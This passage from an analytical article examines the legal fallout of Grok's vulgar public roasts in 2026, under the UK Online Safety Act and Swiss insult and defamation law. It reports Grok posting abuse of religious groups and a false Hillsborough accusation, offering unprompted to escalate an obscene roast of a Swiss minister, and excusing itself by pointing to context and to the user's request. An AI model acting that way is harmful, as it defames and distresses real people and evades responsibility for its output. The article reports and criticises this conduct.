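| Causing harassment, alarm or distress | Threatening or abusive | Awareness that the words might be threatening or abusive, and somebody in sight or hearing whom they were likely to distress |

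Parliament deliberately created the large gap between the first two rows. Under section 29J of the same Act, the religious hatred offences do not restrict "ridicule, insult or abuse" of religions or of their followers' beliefs and practices. Profanities about Islam or Hinduism are therefore very unlikely to meet the test. Abuse of Muslims or Hindus as people is not protected by section 29J, but it is an offence only if it is threatening and someone intended to stir up hatred, which xAI presumably did not.

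The legal test for race is different. If Grok's replies insulted people for being Pakistani or Indian, a prosecutor would need to show only that the replies were likely to cause racial hatred. Harris called them "racist vitriol", which suggests that some may have contained such insults. But whether they were illegal could depend on their exact wording, which Sky didn't print.

This makes "hate speech" an ambiguous label for the episode. Its ordinary meaning covers abuse of Muslims and Hindus reasonably well, but some of the same posts could be lawful under English criminal law.

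### Tragedy abuse and Grok's legal advice

Grok's claim that football fans aren't protected was correct in a limited sense, because the offences of stirring up hatred cover only groups defined by race, religion or sexual orientation.

But the bottom two rows of the table don't mention protected groups, and prosecutors have brought cases over written tragedy abuse as well as chants. In June 2023 a Manchester United supporter wore a shirt to the FA Cup final with the number 97 and the words "Not Enough", a reference to the Hillsborough dead. He pleaded guilty to displaying threatening or abusive writing likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress, and the court fined him £1,000 and banned him from matches for four years.

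Grok's claim that its own post had a "different context" from the cases that reached court has some merit. The man in the shirt was standing in a crowd, where people couldn't help seeing it, and the offence requires somebody within sight or hearing. It is less clear how that requirement applies to a reply deep in a thread. But the fact that a user had asked for banter, which Grok gave as its excuse, is not in itself a defence.

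The more serious offence requires an intent to distress people and a victim who was distressed. That would be hard to show for xAI. It might be easier to show for the user whom Charlotte Hennessy recognized as having targeted bereaved families before, since the request was also public and named Hillsborough. Repeated targeting can also amount to harassment under a separate 1997 law.

At the hearing on 9 March, the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale raised the new offence of false communication, though he was asking about deepfakes. The offence requires a sender who knows that the message is false and intends it to cause real harm. The user hadn't asked Grok to blame the fans for Hillsborough, and an offence that depends on knowledge is hard to apply to a model's error. The falsehood, which was the worst thing about the post, is therefore probably the hardest part to prosecute.

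### What X had to do, and the penalties

Even if some of the posts were illegal, that alone would not put X in breach of the Act, because the Act's duties are about systems. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) summarizes these duties. X must assess the risk of illegal content on its service, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering priority illegal content, minimize how long it stays up, and take it down swiftly once X knows about it. X must also give users an easy way to report it. The duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025.

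The removals on 8 March are relevant to the last of these, but X may find its risk assessment harder to defend. xAI itself explained in July 2025 how users could draw Grok into hate speech, so X could hardly call a repeat unforeseeable. Ofcom would want to know what X had written down about that risk and what it had done since, neither of which is public.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X's revenue is above £180 million, so the 10% limit applies. In the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it in Britain. Much of the March coverage mentioned this possibility, but Ofcom had said in February that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression.

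These powers are also badly suited to a craze that spreads over a weekend. Oliver Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explained in *Online Safety Act*, an October letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can start the court process only while a service is still in breach. Even an interim order requires about as much evidence as a full one. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to act at once in urgent cases. With the powers it had in March, Ofcom could do little that weekend except contact X and start asking questions.

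### The government and the free-speech objection

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said they went against "British values and decency". It said chatbots which let users share content must prevent illegal content, "including hatred and abusive material", and that the government would act where AI services weren't doing enough.

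Free-speech advocates have good reason to dislike this statement, in which the department made the law sound broader than it is. Decency and British values are not tests under the Act, hatred is not a crime in itself, and abusive material is illegal only in some circumstances. An early version of the bill would have required the largest platforms to deal with some material that was legal but harmful to adults, but the government dropped that part in November 2022 after objections about free speech. European human rights law, which binds Britain, also protects speech that offends, shocks or disturbs.

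The British government had threatened to ban X two months earlier, so a minister's disapproval puts more pressure on the company, which may delete lawful jokes as a precaution. Starmer had also just been the target of one of the most famous roasts, which gives his government an interest in calling vulgar posts irresponsible.

I think the objection is right about the wording but weaker on what happened. The department was responding to the abuse of religions and the mockery of the dead, and the coverage reports no official complaint about the roast of Starmer. Politicians are allowed to call lawful speech disgusting. X said it had acted under its own policies, which forbid more than the law does. In April, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said in *Grok*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about enforcement over Grok's content, that such decisions were for Ofcom alone.

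Hillsborough is also a special case because the police first spread the accusation against the supporters, so a government that rejects it is partly correcting the state's own record. The government would have done better to say that the accusation was false, without mentioning British values.

### Ofcom and the rules on chatbots since March

Ofcom knew about the posts by 8 March but doesn't appear to have opened a case about them. Its actions since then relate to them only indirectly.

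Ofcom's main step on hate speech came on 15 May, when it accepted public commitments from X (Ofcom, 2026). X promised to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours, with both figures measured over three months. It also promised to consult experts about its reporting system, block access in Britain to accounts run by banned terrorist groups, and send Ofcom data every quarter for a year. The commitments came out of a program that Ofcom had started the previous December, before the vulgar roasts. Ofcom said they were separate from its Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

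They would have made little difference in March. They apply to posts that people report through X's tool for content illegal in Britain, so they don't stop Grok from writing a post. The Hillsborough reply was up for less than 24 hours by the time Harris wrote about it, and X could leave a similar one up just as long and still meet the target. The target is also for reviewing posts, not removing them. Reviews had become faster by October, when Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report, but Ofcom was still concerned about how well X was taking down illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

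On the same day, 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the January investigation. It had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the duties concerning children to concentrate on illegal content. The case still covers X's general risk assessment, so a finding about how X assessed Grok could also matter for hate speech. But Ofcom mentions intimate images and child abuse material in its description of the case, not religion or football. In October Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision, and it hoped to publish another update before the end of the year.

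The gap for private chats has had more political attention. City AM reported on 16 February that Starmer planned to bring AI chatbots under the Act, with the warning that "no platform gets a free pass". Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) of 22 June describes research on chatbot services in connection with its duties under the Act. Starmer's plan would matter much less for the March posts than for the Grok app, because Grok published those posts on a social network, where the duties already applied, and a wider definition of a regulated chatbot would not make a lawful insult illegal.

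## The Swiss criminal complaint and the continued use of vulgar roasts, March to December 2026

On 10 March, two days after Sky reported that X was investigating, Grok wrote an obscene roast of Karin Keller-Sutter, Switzerland's finance minister. She filed a criminal complaint, and prosecutors in Bern opened an investigation that could test whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot posts. Musk himself continued to request vulgar roasts.

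### From the request to the investigation

Keller-Sutter is one of seven members of the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, and held its rotating presidency in 2025. The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026) translates part of the request, in which the user called her "Federal Councillor KKS, my favourite chick" and asked for crude street language. Grok answered with expletives about the minister and her work. According to Reuters, it then asked whether the user wanted something more extreme or another target. Musk had told people on Joe Rogan's podcast to keep pushing Grok for something worse, but in this case Grok offered to go further without being pushed.

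The user had deleted the exchange by 12 March. Reports give two dates for the finance minister's complaint. The Next Web says 20 March, while a spokesman for the Bern prosecutors gave 24 March in Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok’s Sexist Outburst* (2026). She may have sent the complaint on Friday the 20th, and the office may have registered it on Tuesday the 24th.

She asked prosecutors to pursue "persons unknown" for insult and defamation, because she knew the user only by a screen name, and to assess whether X bears responsibility. Several news outlets incorrectly reported in headlines that she had sued Grok.

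The Swiss newspaper Tages-Anzeiger broke the story, and other outlets followed on 1 April. Later in April, the Bern prosecutors confirmed that they were investigating, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*. About a week later, Keller-Sutter spoke about the case for the first time. In Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister fights for ‘decency’ against Grok*, she calls it "of criminal relevance" and says that if disrespect is now mainstream, she is fighting for the opposite.

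As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a charge, a conviction or a decision to drop the case. This is little indication of how the case is progressing, because the authorities have until March 2030 to act. The Swiss Confederation's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) sets a four-year time limit for offences against personal honor.

Keller-Sutter can still withdraw the complaint, but withdrawing it against one suspect withdraws it against all of them. She therefore can't drop it against the user and leave prosecutors to pursue only X.

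### What Swiss law punishes

The code offers three offences for the words themselves and two routes to the company or the people who run it:

| Possible defendant | Article | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 177, insult | An intentional attack on someone's honor | 90 daily penalty units |
| The user | 173, defamation | An accusation, made to a third party, that could damage someone's reputation | A monetary penalty |
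| The user | 174, willful defamation | The same, plus knowledge that the accusation was false | Three years in prison |
| The company | 102, corporate liability | An offence within the business that nobody can trace to an individual because the business is badly organized | A fine of 5 million francs |
| The person responsible for publication | 322bis, failure to prevent an illegal publication | That the author is out of reach, and that this person failed to stop the post | Three years in prison if intentional, a fine if negligent |

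The court sets the amount of a daily penalty unit according to the offender's means, so 90 units cost a richer offender more.

Swiss insult law covers swearing at one person. Unlike the British offences of stirring up hatred, it requires neither a threat nor a protected group. Defamation requires an accusation about conduct, and the accused can usually avoid punishment by proving that the accusation was true or that they had good grounds for believing it. Reuters' description of the reply suggests insult more than defamation, but neither Reuters nor Bloomberg prints the text, and one invented fact in it could make it defamation.

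An insult doesn't need obscene words either. *Ehrverletzung II* (2026), a set of University of Zurich lecture slides on offences against honor, uses a comic example in which a man compares an official to the tragic hero of Sophocles' most famous play. The hero is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother, but the official doesn't understand the allusion. A filter for obscene words would not catch this insult.

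Reuters wrote that a person responsible for publication who intentionally fails to stop offensive material faces up to three years in prison. That is the general maximum, but the Swiss criminal code also limits this person's penalty to the maximum for the author's offence. If the reply was only an insult, it can't lead to a prison sentence.

The code also lets relatives complain about defamation of someone who died no more than 30 years earlier. If Swiss law applied to the football posts, it could cover a false accusation against Diogo Jota, who died in 2025, but not one against the people who died at Hillsborough in 1989.

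### The user

Monika Simmler, a professor of criminal law at the University of St Gallen, sees a good chance of prosecuting people who write such requests, even if they later delete the posts, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister sues ‘misogynistic’ Grok*. World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* reports that a St Gallen professor, probably also Simmler, thinks the user is the most likely to face prosecution, and adds that there is no clear case law.

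The user told Tages-Anzeiger that the request was a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do. That is a poor defense to a charge of insult, because under Article 12 people act intentionally if they think a result is possible and accept it. Someone who tests whether Grok will insult a minister must think that it might.

He could argue more plausibly that he neither wrote the words nor saw them before they appeared. The article on incitement doesn't help prosecutors here, because it applies to someone who gets another person to commit an offence, and Grok is not a person. They would probably have to treat him as the author and Grok as his tool. That argument is sound for insult, since he asked for insults. It would be much weaker if Grok had accused Keller-Sutter of taking bribes, because he hadn't asked for that.

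He may no longer be hard to find. By 17 April, Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* had described him as a Swiss pensioner, and he had already spoken to a newspaper.

### The company

According to Reuters, Keller-Sutter's spokesperson told prosecutors that the people responsible at X may have provided Grok knowing, or even intending, that users could commit crimes with it, or may have violated a duty of care.

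Some evidence supports the theory about knowledge. Musk had recommended vulgar roasts to an audience of millions, and governments had complained in July 2025 about Grok's obscenities toward politicians. The March timing is worse for X because Grok roasted Keller-Sutter the day after Fernández admitted to British MPs that some replies had been unacceptable.

But someone could know that Grok would sometimes insult people without intending this particular insult. Everyone who runs a large social network knows that users will post illegal things on it, so a court would probably want something more specific, which the design of the service might provide. An employee who saw that Grok insulted real people on request and chose not to change it would be in a weaker legal position than one who had tried to prevent it.

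Article 102 allows prosecutors to fine the company itself, but only if an offence happened within the business and nobody can trace it to a person because the company was badly organized. If the pensioner is the offender, the offence can be traced to someone who never worked for X. For a short list of crimes, such as bribery and money laundering, companies are liable simply for failing to take reasonable precautions, but insult and defamation aren't on that list.

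Another obstacle is proving that a chatbot's design harmed someone's reputation. Ars Technica cites lawyers who wrote in Bloomberg Law that this may be hard without knowing how the company trained the chatbot, and AI companies keep that secret. Swiss prosecutors can demand more evidence than a private claimant could, but most of the people and documents they would want are presumably in the United States.

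American cases offer the Swiss prosecutors little guidance. The Next Web mentions that Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its AI had falsely linked to the Capitol riot, and that a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's case over ChatGPT's false claims because he hadn't shown that OpenAI was sufficiently at fault. Both were civil cases about factual errors, whereas the Swiss case concerns abuse that a user requested and falls under criminal law.

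### The person responsible for publication

Under Article 28, normally only the author is liable for an offence committed by publishing something. If the authorities can't identify the author or bring them before a Swiss court, liability passes to the responsible editor or, if there isn't one, to the person responsible for publication. Article 322bis then punishes whoever is liable in the author's place for failing to prevent the offence.

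This rule partly answers The Next Web's question about whether anybody is liable when the user stays anonymous. Somebody at X might be, if a court accepted that a social network, like a newspaper, has a person responsible for publication. But the pensioner has been found, and if he counts as the author and prosecutors can bring him to court, Article 28 protects everyone else involved in the publication.

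Prosecutors who still wanted to charge X would have to dispute who the author was. They could argue that the company wrote the reply, because its model generated every word. They could also cite the code's rule that when a text is published without its author's knowledge, the person responsible for publication is treated as the offender. The user didn't know what Grok would post. But he had asked for that kind of post, so a court might well decide that he knew enough for the rule not to apply.

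The duty of care fits Article 322bis best, because that article also covers negligence, while insult has to be intentional. An investigation already under way on 8 March would be useful evidence that someone at X should have foreseen the roast. The penalty for negligence would be small, though, since fines under the code are normally capped at 10,000 francs. Prosecutors would also have to name an individual, because corporate liability doesn't apply to offences that carry only a fine.

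Simmler's published comments are about the users, and Ars Technica notes that she gave no view on the risk for X or xAI. The best expert assessment available therefore supports the part of the complaint about users, which is the least novel part.

### Why a public reply is riskier for the company

If the pensioner had asked for the same roast in a private chat, only he would have read it. Keller-Sutter would probably never have heard about it, and there would have been no publication for Article 322bis to cover. If he had then posted the text himself, the company could have said it only supplied a tool.

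X can normally say that it only hosts other people's posts. That argument does not work well for Grok's public replies, because the same group of companies wrote the insult, posted it from its own account and ran the site where people read it.

Beck and Nussbaum (2026), in *KI ohne Verantwortung?*, make a related argument about Grok's sexualized images. They argue that the problem goes beyond individual misconduct when one platform has the power to generate content, distribute it and design the system. They also raise the question of Musk's criminal responsibility as the central decision-maker. Insults are less serious than sexualized images of children, but X held all three powers in both cases.

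It is not completely certain that the Swiss roast was a public reply. The Next Web describes it as a post by the chatbot on Keller-Sutter's feed. Swissinfo says the pensioner shared the generated post on X himself, and Reuters says he published it and later deleted both his chat and Grok's post. Users can't ordinarily delete a post from another account, which suggests that he may have shared it from his own. But when Mei and colleagues looked into missing Grok replies, they usually found that the request was gone too, so Grok's reply may have disappeared with his request.

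Prosecutors should be able to settle this point easily, and it matters a great deal for X. If the pensioner posted the text himself, X's position is close to what it would be in the private case.

### Misogyny or political speech

The finance ministry says that the reply was "blatant denigration of a woman", not protected speech or part of a political debate. A spokesperson told the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag that vulgar insults are a crime in Switzerland and that hatred of women has to be fought.

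Simone Eymann of the Public Discourse Foundation, a Swiss group that works against online hate, supports the complaint. She told Swissinfo that the effects of online abuse range from sleep disorders to anxiety attacks, and that some victims withdraw from public life. A study by the Technical University of Munich and the organization HateAid found that nearly one in four politically engaged women in Germany who had experienced such abuse had considered ending their professional engagement. Eymann also worries that tools like Grok produce in seconds insults that used to take some effort.

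Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in the United States, takes the opposing view. He argues that free speech has to cover statements that offend, shock or disturb, above all when they are about politicians. He sees the complaint as part of a wider trend of governments objecting to what chatbots say about their leaders. His examples include India's complaint to Google after its model suggested that some experts considered Modi's policies fascist, and the Turkish and Polish reactions to Grok. He says that whether the Swiss post was legal depends on its wording.

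The comparison with Turkey goes too far in one respect, because Turkey has a special law against insulting its president. The Swiss offence of insult protects everyone equally, carries no prison term and is prosecuted only if the insulted person complains. Even so, when a minister complains about a citizen's joke, state prosecutors pursue the case, and the prospect of an investigation could deter people from making legal jokes.

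The ministry has a good case that the user wanted sexist abuse, since "my favourite chick" refers to her sex rather than her politics. It is harder to accept that the reply had nothing to do with politics, because Reuters says the expletives were partly about her work. Satire can be both vulgar and political, as the case for leaving the first three roasts alone assumed.

The complaint against the user probably threatens satire less than the request to examine X does. Swiss satirists are already subject to the insult law, and convicting one pensioner wouldn't extend it. But if X became liable whenever Grok insulted a politician, the easiest way to comply would be to have Grok refuse all such jokes, including the legal ones. A narrower duty, such as acting on a known pattern of sexist abuse, would restrict satire less, but prosecutors would have to find a basis for it in a code that mostly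 deals with individual offences.

People also seem less willing to defend insults from AI than insults from people. In the think tank's 2025 index, 61% of Americans said that free speech should include insulting the US flag, but only a minority wanted AI models to be able to produce offensive content about the flag or their religion.

The complaint is also politically awkward for Keller-Sutter, because in early 2025 she praised a Munich speech in which US Vice President JD Vance attacked German police operations against people accused of posting anti-feminist comments. Her spokesperson now says she praised only part of the speech. NZZ am Sonntag expects an open conflict with the United States. Swissinfo considers one possible, and notes that the Trump administration has sanctioned officials involved in the EU's regulation of AI and social media. There is no sign yet that the US government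 has reacted to the Swiss case.

### Musk and Billie Eilish

On 27 August 2026 the singer Billie Eilish advertised a new perfume on X. Two days later Musk replied by asking Grok to roast her as a hypocrite for criticizing capitalism and "stolen land" while selling perfume and living in luxury. PinkNews' *Elon Musk publicly asks Grok for ‘vulgar’ roast of Billie Eilish* reproduces the exchange.

Grok first gave a short, dry summary of the argument Musk had supplied. Musk called it "far too short" and "boring", and told Grok to make it "at least a little vulgar, longer and wittier". The next version portrayed Eilish as lecturing from a $14 million palace and selling an $88 perfume so that fans could "reek of her contradiction". Its only vulgarity was a swear word in a pun on eau de toilette. Musk replied that this version was "a little better".

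This was a short version of the recipe he gave on Rogan's podcast. It also continued a quarrel from November 2025, when Eilish had called him a coward, with several obscenities, over what his wealth could do for global causes, and he had answered that she was "not the sharpest tool in the shed". She is rich and famous enough to answer back, so the roast is fairly easy to defend as satire. But it also makes factual claims about the prices and the house, and PinkNews doesn't say whether Grok got them right.

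The mild answer may reflect Musk's milder requests rather than a new safeguard. His first request didn't mention vulgarity, and his second asked for only a little. In March, users had asked for "extremely vulgar" language and told Grok not to hold back. The exchange does show that almost six months after X began its investigation, Grok still made a public insult ruder on request, and the company's owner was still showing people how to ask.

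### Other complaints after April

Public figures and governments kept bringing cases over Grok, but the major ones since April have been about images. British Labour MP Jess Asato filed a claim in June, alleging that xAI had breached data protection law and misused private information. In July she asked for a court order to stop Grok from making sexualized images of her without her consent, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

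On 23 November the US states of Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits over sexualized images, including images of children. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon accuses the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safety. A company spokesperson replied that people had deliberately broken the terms of service to get such images, and that the company had promptly tightened the image generator's protections against explicit pictures of minors and real people. The statement, as Silverman quotes it, doesn't mention insults.

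Courts can also define a ban on images more easily. In late March a Dutch court ordered xAI and Grok not to generate or distribute pictures that undress people or show them in sexualized poses with little or no clothing. An order against insulting people would be much vaguer and would raise the question of whether the insults are satire.

Blaming users is also less convincing for the roasts than for the images. The company can point to its rules against undressing people, but Musk has repeatedly and publicly asked for vulgar roasts.
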